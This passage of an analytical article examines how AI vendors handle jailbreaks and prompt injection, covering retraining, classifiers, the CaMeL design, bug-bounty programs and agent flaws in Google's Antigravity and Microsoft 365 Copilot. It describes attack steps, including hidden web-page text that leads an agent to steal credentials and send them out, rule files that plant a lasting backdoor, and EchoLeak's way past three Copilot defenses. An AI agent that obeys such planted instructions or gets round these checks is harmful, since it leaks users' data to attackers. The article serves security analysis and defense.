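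The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. The most effective attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the other copy.

He and colleagues think this happened partly because many of the attacks were near copies. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

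To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack and built a dictionary of strategies as each collection grew. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine intervals.

The main result is less solid than the percentages make it look. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that they amount to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that the team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four combinations of model and training method. But the gap was only one or two tasks in two of those three, and the larger collection did better by one task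 in the fourth.

The study is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a safer agent, but only weak evidence that they do harm. The largest collection gave the best results. It contained 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, gathered by a tool the researchers built that earned an extra reward for using a new strategy. Retraining on these attacks brought the worst result down to 20% with the method used in the main comparison and to 2.5% with another method.

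The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent trains. When He and colleagues tested it on three models against attackers that could revise an injection about 250 times, the attackers' success rate on the most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 92.5% to 10%. On the other two, it ended at 5% or less. This is progress toward closing a class of attacks, but the attackers relied on a small model to write the injections, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

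Earlier tests of Meta-SecAlign, a defense that also relies on retraining, give a reason for this caution. He and colleagues' attackers beat it at most 12.5% of the time. Nasr and colleagues beat it 96% of the time, although its developers had reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The two tests differed in several ways, but the gap shows how much a defense's measured strength depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how many resources that would take. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario the researchers compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

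Retraining against jailbreaks also does not stop every attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that more weaknesses remained than overall averages suggest.

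Retraining can make an agent less useful, because it may learn to stop working whenever a document looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. When He and colleagues used standard retraining on attacks from the two published tools, the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%. Another small model, Llama-8B, fell from 40% to as low as 15%. PIPETTE avoided this loss by giving the agent feedback on individual words of its reasoning and actions, as well as on whether the whole task succeeded. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after this retraining.

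For a commercial model, retraining is also likely to be the slowest of these remedies, because the vendor has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else before releasing it.

### Adding a classifier

A vendor can add a classifier, a separate model that inspects text and blocks what it classifies as forbidden, without changing the original model. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content, then uses it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and retrain only the classifiers, which should be much quicker than retraining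 the chatbot.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for whole classes of attack. It describes two that got past the older classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in coded language that looks innocent without the question. Anthropic responded to both with one change, a classifier that reads the answer together with the question.

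Testers then tried to break the old and new systems. They counted a jailbreak as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. Four jailbreaks of the old system worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the new system worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. Anthropic had made two families of attack harder but had not eliminated either.

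The new classifier needed 50% more computing power, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. This check read the chatbot's internal signals as it wrote and sent about 5.5% of conversations on for fuller inspection. The combined system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power. In a background trial on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original version in 2025. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

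The savings are clearer than the gain in security. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the old one, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The refusal rate is low partly because the classifier covers a narrow subject. A classifier meant to catch every kind of forbidden answer would probably block many more legitimate questions.

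Prompt injections are harder for classifiers to detect, because a planted instruction can read like an ordinary office memo. Nasr and colleagues tested four prompt-injection classifiers and evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Their automated attacker could see the classifiers' confidence scores, which most real attackers can't. The researchers still considered the classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

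These filters can also keep the agent from completing the user's task. In He and colleagues' tests, a filter called PromptGuard cut the success rate of one kind of attack on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.24%. It did this by discarding the whole suspicious document, including the information the user had asked for. During those attacks, the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks, half as many as with no defense.

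### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Some designs assume that the model will be fooled and try to contain the harm. The best known is CaMeL, which splits an agent into two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. Its answers go into the program as data, and the planning model never sees them.

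Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarize them and emails the result to the colleague. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger as well, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the program has no step for emailing a stranger, and the notes cannot add one.

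The attacker could still make the summary false. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker might also change where the summary goes. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, so extra rules can prevent this by checking the data before a tool runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) contrasts these controls with retraining and defensive prompts, which offer no formal guarantee.

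Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to others. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On GPT-4.1, one of the more vulnerable models, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. One agent had pasted untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. The researchers changed the software so that agents send instructions and data separately, and after that no attack succeeded. This looks much more like an ordinary security repair than retraining does, because it closed a specific hole with a known cause, even though the models were as easy to fool as before.

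The attacks in this test were not especially strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. That matters less for CaMeL than it would for retraining, because a better-worded injection still can't add a step to a program that the planning model has already written.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The repair for teams of agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had a smaller loss on simpler tasks, from 62% to 58%. Some loss is hard to avoid because the planning model must decide what to do before it has read anything. For example, an agent built this way can't simply follow the instructions in a trusted colleague's email.

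Developers also have to rebuild the agent around this design and document what each tool returns. They don't have to wait for a new model, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning. CaMeL doesn't stop a plain chatbot from explaining how to steal a car, because the chatbot has no tools to keep the text away from.

### Why a lower rate is not a patch

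Once an engineer patches a missing permission check, the same attack fails however many times it is tried. Attacks on a model that has become more resistant still succeed occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The same formula applies to a triager's attempts to reproduce a behavior.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
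|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even a 1% success rate per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, which a script can make quickly. Cutting the rate from 20% to 1% is still worthwhile, because it lowers the attacker's chance over 10 attempts from 89% to 10%. The attacker needs about three attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate and 69 at the lower one, and every extra attempt gives the vendor another opportunity to notice.

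Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can greatly overstate an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a document describing the tests a developer ran on a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.6% chance of at least one success in each scenario, so the attacker should have broken practically all 40, but it broke 27.

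The average rate combines scenarios where the attacker often succeeded with others where it never did, so its successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios than the formula assumes. VentureBeat reports a similar result for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, where the formula predicts near certainty. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

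So applying the formula to an average rate tends to overstate the danger to any one target. It doesn't overstate the total damage when an attacker emails thousands of people, because the expected number of victims depends only on the average rate.

### The same model against a better attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder noted that no attack had worked in 129 browser scenarios and suggested in a headline that Anthropic might have solved prompt injection for browsers.

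By September, Gray Swan, the security company that supplies the attacker for Anthropic's coding tests, had built a stronger attacker by training it longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against three models that reasoned before acting. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's "probes", which inspect tool output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
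|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold because the attacker had improved. Even with probes, the stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers rarely get such practice. The figures therefore don't predict how often real attacks will succeed, but they show that a low success rate holds only for the attackers tested, whereas a patched permission check stops better attackers too.

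The Fable 5.1 result also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. When a separate classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through this fallback, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is immune. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

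Anthropic had better results with browsers. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest protection, which adds a check on the agent's actions, none succeeded in 110 scenarios. But professional testers had developed those attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the new defenses. The sample is also fairly small. If attacks could break 2.7% of such scenarios, a sample of 110 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

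OpenAI's figures show a similar remaining gap. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October the company rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 got through. PromptArmor's newer benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4, though PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in the problem.

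### Hidden text that fooled some chatbots and not others

Comparing vendors gives a rough test of whether a behavior can be fixed. If an attack works on one company's chatbot but fails on another's, then vulnerability to at least that attack is not an unavoidable result of using a language model.

In 2025 the security company FireTail tried hiding instructions in characters that a model can read but a person can't see. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the trick worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. FireTail told Google, which replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

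The comparison is good evidence that Google could have closed this class of attack. This class is unusually easy to close, since ordinary code could remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model. FireTail tested the products from outside, so its results don't show whether the three that resisted had such a filter or a better-trained model.

Google argued that the fix would do no good, not that it was impossible. Its reasoning was presumably that a scammer who can't use invisible text will use something else. That is partly right, because removing invisible characters doesn't stop visible instructions. But a user who reads an email before asking Gemini about it has a chance of noticing an instruction only if it is visible. BGR adds that users can connect Gemini to their Gmail inbox, where strangers can send them text.

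The test is much weaker evidence about fixability in general. ChatGPT resisted this trick in 2025, the same year OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A vendor can block one class of attack completely and still have others that it can only make less likely to succeed.

### How often Google acted on AI reports

About one in six of the AI reports Google received in the first year, or roughly 23, led to a mitigation. Brown and Jaycox called this similar to the rate across Google's wider bounty program. If problems in AI products were generally much harder to act on than other problems, the AI rate should have been lower.

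The other five-sixths weren't necessarily unfixable. Every bounty program receives mistaken, trivial and duplicate reports, which is probably why the rate for Google's other products is no higher.

But Brown and Jaycox give a single rate for all the AI reports, which covered different kinds of problems. The program's new bug types included prompt injection and training data extraction, and some researchers were finding problems in areas that Google had excluded, such as jailbreaks. The overall rate of one in six is consistent with Google acting on many of the reports about data leaks and none about jailbreaks.

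## Whether a report is worth paying for when no patch follows

If jailbreak reports never led Google to fix anything, that would be a reason not to pay for them only if a bounty could have no other benefit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mozilla have all offered money for jailbreaks without making payment depend on a patch, and their programs give some idea of what the other benefits are.

### What Anthropic got for $95,000

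In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased defense, an early version of the classifiers that block help with weapons. About 800 people applied. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 of them, and about 183 actively participated.

Anthropic gave contestants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had put the questions to a model without safeguards and used the answers to write a scoring guide for each question. A contestant's answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average score. The reward rose with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, and for most of the program contestants got one more try after learning which answers had passed.

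Nobody got all ten, but Anthropic received 113 reports and paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long participants had worked. It estimated that they worked 4,720 hours in total, so it paid about $20 an hour for testing by people it had chosen for their experience and judgment.

The bounty mainly measured how hard the defense was to beat. If contestants find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So 4,720 hours without a success suggests that a universal jailbreak would take at least about 1,600 hours to find on average, or about 1,100 using Anthropic's low estimate of the hours worked. This is rough, since a few experts may achieve as much as a hundred beginners. The bounty also tested a prototype that would have been hard to sell, because it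 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

The failed attempts were useful too. Anthropic reran a tenth of the contestants' prompts to compare its defenses, and about 14% succeeded with safety training alone and 0.5% with classifiers checking both input and output. Anthropic also used jailbreaks to measure how much they damage the model's answers. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some cut the model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, so an attacker who used them to get past the safeguards would have had a much less capable assistant.

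One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had exposed a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic found this ordinary software bug by paying people to look for jailbreaks.

The contest also exposed weaknesses in its scoring. Many of the best-scoring entries either used wording so innocent that the answer was less dangerous, or drew out a very long answer that collected points through volume. When a vendor pays by a fixed standard, some of what it learns will be how to beat that standard.

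### Settling the arguments before the reports arrive

The contest avoided most of the problems vendors raise about jailbreak bounties, because Anthropic made the difficult decisions in advance. Staff knew which model and safeguards a contestant had used. They didn't have to estimate how harmful a researcher's chosen subject was, and they had a pass mark for deciding whether a vague answer counted. Requiring one method to work on every question also addressed the problem that jailbreaks are endless, since very few methods may be able to get all ten forbidden answers, even if countless methods can get one.

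OpenAI's early rounds also handled duplicates simply. The full prize went to the first universal jailbreak, so OpenAI didn't need to decide whether a later winner had used the same trick. The company in the car-theft example could choose eight questions about stealing cars, leave its chatbot unchanged for a week and pay the first person whose prompt got all eight answers, without deciding whether the retired thief's story and the locksmith's exam were the same flaw.

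| Round | System tested | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers | Ten weapons questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Classifiers in a public demo | Eight chemical weapons questions | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Weapons questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing | Its latest model and classifiers | Preset biology questions | $35,000 |
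| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, later in 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (and GPT-5.5 until July 27) | Preset biology challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic opened the February 2025 round to the public for a week. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. Nobody got through all eight questions for the first five days, and then four entrants did. Anthropic decided that one had a universal jailbreak, one was borderline, and the other two didn't qualify. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including prizes for two who hadn't won under the original terms.

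A program graded the answers, and Anthropic later estimated that rerunning it with corrections would have changed 0.26% of the results. This is encouraging for anyone worried about how much work triage takes, since people had to judge only a handful of difficult entries. But the program could compare each answer with one from an unguarded model, which a vendor doesn't have when a stranger submits a jailbreak on a subject of their own choosing.

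The later programs are private. Anthropic (2025) said it kept the May round invitation-only so it could give timely feedback. When that round ended, it moved the participants to a continuing program. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now accepts reports at any time from approved researchers and gives them free access to a copy of its newest protected model for testing. It pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak is novel.

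OpenAI has moved the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get all five answers from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program continuous and doubled the reward to $50,000, more than the base maximum Pogorelec reported for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. The increase might mean that these jailbreaks had become very hard to find, or that too few capable people were looking.

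### Holding a model back and buying time

Anthropic ran its 2024 and May 2025 bounty rounds on defenses it hadn't released, so a bad result could still have changed its plans. Once a model is on sale, acting on the same result can cost much more.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

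Anthropic said the finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The finding did not come through a bounty. An earlier private report might not have prevented the suspension, but it would have given Anthropic time to test the technique and prepare a mitigation before having to explain the problem to a government.

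SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty on Fable 5 had already run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, that rules out only universal jailbreaks that take less than about 330 hours to find. It also provides little evidence about narrower ones, such as Amazon's.

The episode led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that helped a model find a famous old vulnerability would have rated highly before anyone knew of it, but would rate zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

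The jailbreak rating scale that Anthropic is working on with Google and other companies lets reviewers raise the final rating if a jailbreak has no near-term mitigation. This reverses the fixability argument by treating the lack of a fix as a reason to take the report more seriously. Google's own bounty excludes jailbreaks, partly because Google may be unable to fix them. The scale is an early draft and doesn't commit anyone to paying for reports.

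### Mozilla's open market for jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0DIN, founded in 2024, comes closest to the open-ended public bounty that vendors say wouldn't work. Anyone who meets its eligibility rules can report flaws in widely used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Its terms, updated in October 2026, require a model flaw to be in the model itself and not in the software around it, whereas most vendors accept flaws in that software and exclude flaws in the model.

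0DIN buys reports of flaws in AI models and then offers the details to the vendor, but the researcher's payment doesn't depend on what the vendor does with them. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety rules and up to $15,000 for extracting its weights. Some jailbreaks earn nothing, such as getting Claude to discuss illegal drugs. A researcher can first send a short summary, and 0DIN promises to say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and what it might be worth. It aims to check the full report within two weeks and pay within 30 days of signing a contract.

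Later reporters can also earn part of the reward. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full amount, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. For more serious flaws, researchers who report the same flaw within seven days split the money. These rules are less all-or-nothing than an ordinary duplicate decision, but they don't define when two jailbreaks count as the same.

0DIN publishes a model flaw only after deciding that it no longer seriously affects mainstream models, which could take a very long time. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes a researcher's finding that a malicious email could make Gemini give the recipient a false summary of unread messages. 0DIN dates the disclosure to February 4, 2025, and published the flaw five months later.

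The reports keep some value for 0DIN after it has paid for them, because it runs its whole collection of jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the suspension cut the test short. 0DIN also sells a scanner, so it has an interest in convincing people that old jailbreaks matter. (Hall blames the suspension on a jailbreak published by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, whereas Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report.)

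Pliny posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on subjects including explosives, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. A contest with preset questions would have given both sides a standard to check the results against.

Google's planned research grants would pay for a researcher's time, so Google wouldn't have to judge individual reports or pay for every variation the researcher found. But Brown and Jaycox gave no amounts or dates for the grants, and Google still excluded jailbreaks when it opened its AI bounty in October 2025.

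### Paying for flaws in chips and defenses

Hardware makers faced a similar problem in 2018, when researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws that included Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its memory cache, which an attacker can use to work out secrets such as passwords. Software and firmware updates could block some of the attacks, though they often slowed the computers, but they couldn't change the design of chips that were already in millions of machines.

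Intel responded in February 2018 by offering up to $250,000 for flaws of this general kind, known as side channels, that originated in its hardware and could be exploited by software. The offer ran until the end of the year. In March, Microsoft opened its own temporary program, which offered up to $250,000 for a new category of attack, up to $200,000 for a way around the defenses it had added to Windows or its cloud service, and up to $25,000 for another example of a known flaw in Windows or its browser.

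AI vendors could handle known limitations through pricing, as Microsoft did. Processors were already known to leak information in this way, but Microsoft still paid for new examples. It offered ten times as much for findings that would change its understanding of the problem.

Microsoft had been paying for general techniques since 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around the protections built into Windows. Microsoft explained that a new technique was worth more than a single bug because it could help the company build defenses against a whole class of attacks. Researchers could earn up to $50,000 more by proposing a defense. Microsoft was paying for information about defenses it already expected people to get around.

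Intel and Microsoft both paid large sums for findings that might lead only to partial protection, though these precedents aren't perfect matches for jailbreaks. Intel could change its next chips, and Microsoft's engineers could study exactly how a technique worked and decide whether they had seen it before. With a jailbreak, even the vendor may not know why the wording succeeded.

### What is left of the fixability argument

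Vendors can reply that the successful AI programs are much narrower than what critics are asking for. Anthropic turned away about half the applicants in 2024. Its public contest lasted a week and covered eight questions. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing particular safeguards against particular weapons, where they most wanted outside help and had staff ready to use it. The people receiving reports would not have needed one about rude language or a car-theft story.

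That reply is a good defense of entry requirements and strict rules but a weaker defense of time limits, since both companies now run their programs continuously. 0DIN also shows that a jailbreak bounty can stay open to the public. But it pays modest amounts for ordinary jailbreaks and uses the reports in its own business, so its survival doesn't prove that a similar program would be worth the cost to OpenAI or Google.

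These cases show that a report can be valuable without a patch, though similar reports eventually add little. By the time somebody sends a fortieth role-play prompt about stealing cars, the vendor has probably learned most of what it will learn from such prompts, and blocking that one leaves the others working. A vendor can therefore reasonably refuse to promise money for every jailbreak. It has a much weaker case for rejecting a universal jailbreak on a dangerous subject, or a technique its own testers missed, merely because its engineers don't yet know how to stop it.

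## What the exclusions mean for AI agents

A chatbot that follows a stranger's hidden instruction may give a rude or false answer, which its user can ignore. If an agent makes the same mistake, it can send the user's files to the stranger. The vendor may be equally unable to train the mistake out of either. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) says that a model's mistakes "start being exploitable" once it has access to someone's email and calendar and the power to act.

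Both of the vendors' arguments are weaker for AI agents. Engineers may have nothing to repair in the model, but they designed the agent's file permissions, network access and approval windows and can change them. And a vendor that has admitted its model can be fooled still hasn't disclosed what a fooled agent can access.

Google's coding tool Antigravity and Microsoft's Copilot assistants are useful test cases because each company rejected some reports but fixed the problems described in others that relied on the same weakness in the model.

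### Antigravity's first week

Google released Antigravity on November 18, 2025. Programmers use it to direct agents that edit files, run commands and browse the web. Google had based it on code licensed from Windsurf, a company to which Rehberger had reported flaws in May. Within days of the release, he showed in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Antigravity had the same flaws.

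Rehberger described five problems. By default, commands ran without approval if the model classified them as safe enough. The model followed instructions written in invisible characters. It could use tools from connected outside services without any approval. It could also leak data in two ways, by opening a web address that contained the data or by displaying an image whose address contained it. In one demonstration, text in a source file made the agent download a program and run it. The models often refused to do this, but Rehberger got past the refusals with both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he regards a model's refusal as a suggestion rather than a security boundary.

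The attack in PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* begins when a programmer gives the agent a link to an online guide. Text in a tiny font halfway down the page gets the agent to collect the programmer's credentials and some code, and send them out through its browser. Two ordinary safeguards failed. A setting stopped the agent's file reader from opening the credentials file, so the agent read it with a terminal command instead. Antigravity's default list of approved websites also included one where anybody can create a page and log the requests it receives, though an engineer could have removed that site in a minute.

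Google responded to the reports with a public page of known issues. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, noted that the page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection, that neither could earn a bounty, and that Google was working to fix them. Another researcher, who had reported data theft through images, said Google had called it intended behavior. That seems inconsistent with working on a fix, though the phrase may be just a stock status in Google's tracker.

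Google had a fair reason not to pay for all of these reports. Several people were reporting the same few flaws at once, and Anderson advises Intigriti's clients that they can suspend a class of reports while their engineers fix the problem. Rehberger guesses that the release surprised Google's security team. But this reason doesn't depend on models being unfixable. Rehberger called the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes", and Google had said that fixes were coming, so "known" seems to have meant here that Google hadn't made the repairs yet.

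PromptArmor published its findings without first disclosing them to Google, because the notice indicated that Google already knew about the risk. So Google presumably learned about the bad entry in its list of websites at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. PromptArmor had also found three ways to steal data without using the browser.

It isn't clear whether the notice covered PromptArmor's attack. As quoted in Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the notice excluded Antigravity's browser agent, which the attack used to send out the stolen data. Willison, however, read it as including attacks through that agent. The attack began in the main agent and ended in the browser agent, so a researcher could reasonably have read the notice either way.

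### A report that Google closed and reopened

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found a flaw in Antigravity the day after its release. A project folder can contain rules for the agent, and Antigravity's standing instructions require the agent to follow them without exception. Mindgard wrote a rule that made the agent overwrite one of Antigravity's settings files. After that, the attacker's command ran every time Antigravity started, even with no project open. Uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity didn't remove the command. The attack worked under the strictest settings, including one that should have kept the agent from accessing files outside the project.

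Mindgard reported this on November 19. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", said it already knew about the issue, and linked to its notice. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the notice. An entry about data theft through formatted text now covered "multiple vectors", and Google had added the words "or by other means". Mindgard published its account that day. Google then wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Its first impression was that the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward, but it left that decision to its panel. Mindgard's account doesn't report either decision.

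Google closed Mindgard's report by citing its notice of known issues, but neither version of the notice fits the report well. The entry on code execution applied to users who let the agent run commands automatically. In the same notice, Google asked researchers to report any attack that worked with that setting off, as Mindgard's did. The entry on data theft didn't mention planting a lasting backdoor, even after Google widened it.

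To its credit, Google corrected itself within hours of Mindgard's objection. But if a less confident researcher had accepted the first answer, the product team might never have received the bug.

### The Antigravity flaw that earned a reward

Seven weeks later, Google received a report from Pillar Security and handled it very differently. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, traces the flaw to a tool that searches for files by name. Antigravity passed the agent's search text to a separate program without checking it, and that program could run files as well as find them. An attacker who fooled the agent with hidden text could have it create a malicious file and then run it through a search.

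CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* describes Antigravity's Secure Mode as Google's highest security setting for its agents. Secure Mode confines the commands an agent runs, but Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool, so the search ran before Secure Mode could check it.

According to Lisichkin, Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026 (CyberScoop gives January 6). Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the flaw as fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26.

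The result, code execution through prompt injection, was almost exactly what Google had listed in November as a known issue. But the cause was a missing input check, a mistake programmers have made and fixed for decades, and Google could fix it without retraining Gemini. Pillar's first demonstration used a direct prompt rather than hidden text, so if Google had judged the report by how the agent came to run the search, it could have dismissed the finding as a user misusing their own session.

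### Copilot and the unopened email

Microsoft's best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft from an AI system in commercial use, although it was researchers testing the product who took the data.

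An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When they later ask Copilot a question about their work, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions, and puts confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's app tries to load the image, it sends the details to the attacker.

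Aim had to get past three defenses. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, so the researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to its recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links in a less common format. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers used an image, which loads without a click. The app loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from any address.

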